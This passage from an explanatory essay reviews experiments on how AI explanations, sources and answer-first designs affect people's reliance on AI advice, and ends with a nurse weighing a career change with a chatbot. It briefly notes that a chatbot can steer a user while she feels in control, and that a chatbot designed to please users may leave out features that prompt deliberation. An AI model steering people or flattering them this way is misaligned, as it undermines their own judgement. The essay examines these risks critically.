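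### Persuasion and overload

An explanation can reduce a user's control over a decision by leading her to stop asking questions too early. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3 per cent of the time. When it gave a wrong answer with an explanation, this fell to 27.6 per cent, almost the same as for right answers with explanations (28.2 per cent).

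Even experts can misread explanations of an AI model and trust it too much. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used charts meant to show what a model had learned. The charts sometimes helped them find missing data, but the professionals often misread the charts and became too confident about using the model, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. Some invented stories to account for oddities in the data.

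Too much information can also make mistakes harder to find. The same article cites a 2018 study in which non-experts had more trouble detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical account of such overload. They suggest that explanations make people question their own reasoning, which uses up working memory and eventually weakens their sense of control. In their model, the rate at which a person's sense of control grows or shrinks depends on the amount of information, *I*:

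rate = a − b × I − c × I²

Here *a* is how fast the sense of control would grow without any explanation, and *b* and *c* set how much processing information reduces that rate. With invented values of 0.06 for *a* and 0.01 for both *b* and *c*, one unit of information gives a rate of 0.04, so the sense of control grows by about 4 per cent a minute. With two units the rate is zero, and with three it is −0.06, so the sense of control shrinks. Margondai and Mouloua conclude that a system should explain more while a person is fresh and less once she is tired.

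The model was tested only in computer simulations, so it remains a hypothesis about people. It also concerns how much control people feel they have, and a user can feel fully in control while a chatbot steers her. A system that withheld information whenever she seemed tired could make her feel better while leaving her less able to object.

### Cheap checks and first answers

The better results suggest that an explanation should make an answer easier to check. Sources can do this, but only if people use them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas other research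 has found that AI search engines often cite pages that do not support their claims.

Another approach is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the advice with their own judgement, and Margondai and Mouloua cite evidence that advice influences people's thinking less when it arrives after a first assessment. But people may then stick with their first answer when they should change it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* describes an experiment by Max Schemmer and others in which people decided whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the verdict of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those of people who had no AI (55.5 per cent).

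A chatbot can also make people think without requiring them to answer first. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people become better at spotting flawed claims when a system asks them questions about its answer. It also notes that people tend to dislike features that make them deliberate, so a company that designs its chatbot to please users has a reason to leave those features out.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that in important decisions, a model could supply arguments without recommending an answer. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let her choose. She would have no recommendation to accept automatically, though the model could still influence her by leaving out a diagnosis.

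### The case from outcomes

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Stefan Buijsman argues that caring about results is itself a reason to want explanations. He is replying to people who think accuracy is enough, who often argue that explanations matter less than results. In high-risk settings, an AI system usually advises a person who makes the final decision, so results depend on when that person follows the system as well as on how often the system is right.

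A more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate.

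Explanations can also improve results later, because they help people appeal against mistakes and developers fix the system. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the error was easy to understand, but many errors are harder to understand without looking inside the system.

One objection is that most experiments with standard explanation methods have found little or no improvement in people's decisions. Buijsman answers that people in these experiments also got no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations had probably failed to make them understand it. This is a fair point, but it means his case depends largely on better explanations than most systems can now give. He accepts that concern for results gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results once people are using it.

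He proposes changing what the system does. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her decision, without understanding the AI. At one health insurer, a program pays claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help. Any customer whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

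The insurer's method would be harder to use in hiring. An insurer can pay one claim and still pay another, but each candidate a program accepts leaves one fewer job for the others. A rejected applicant would still want to know why the program preferred the candidates it accepted.

The sepsis system is a better model for the nurse's chatbot. The chatbot could suggest that he spend a day with an accountant and find out whether his hospital has any jobs without night shifts. He could then base his decision on what he learned, though the chatbot would still have influenced what he looked into.

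None of these experiments used a question like his, because researchers can count over-reliance only when they know the right answer. Committing to an answer before asking the chatbot may suit his decision better than it suited the hotel reviews, because his answer depends partly on his own values, while people judging the reviews had no good reason to prefer their own guesses. If he first writes down what he wants from a job, he can see whether the chatbot told him something new about accountancy or only changed how much regular hours seemed to matter.
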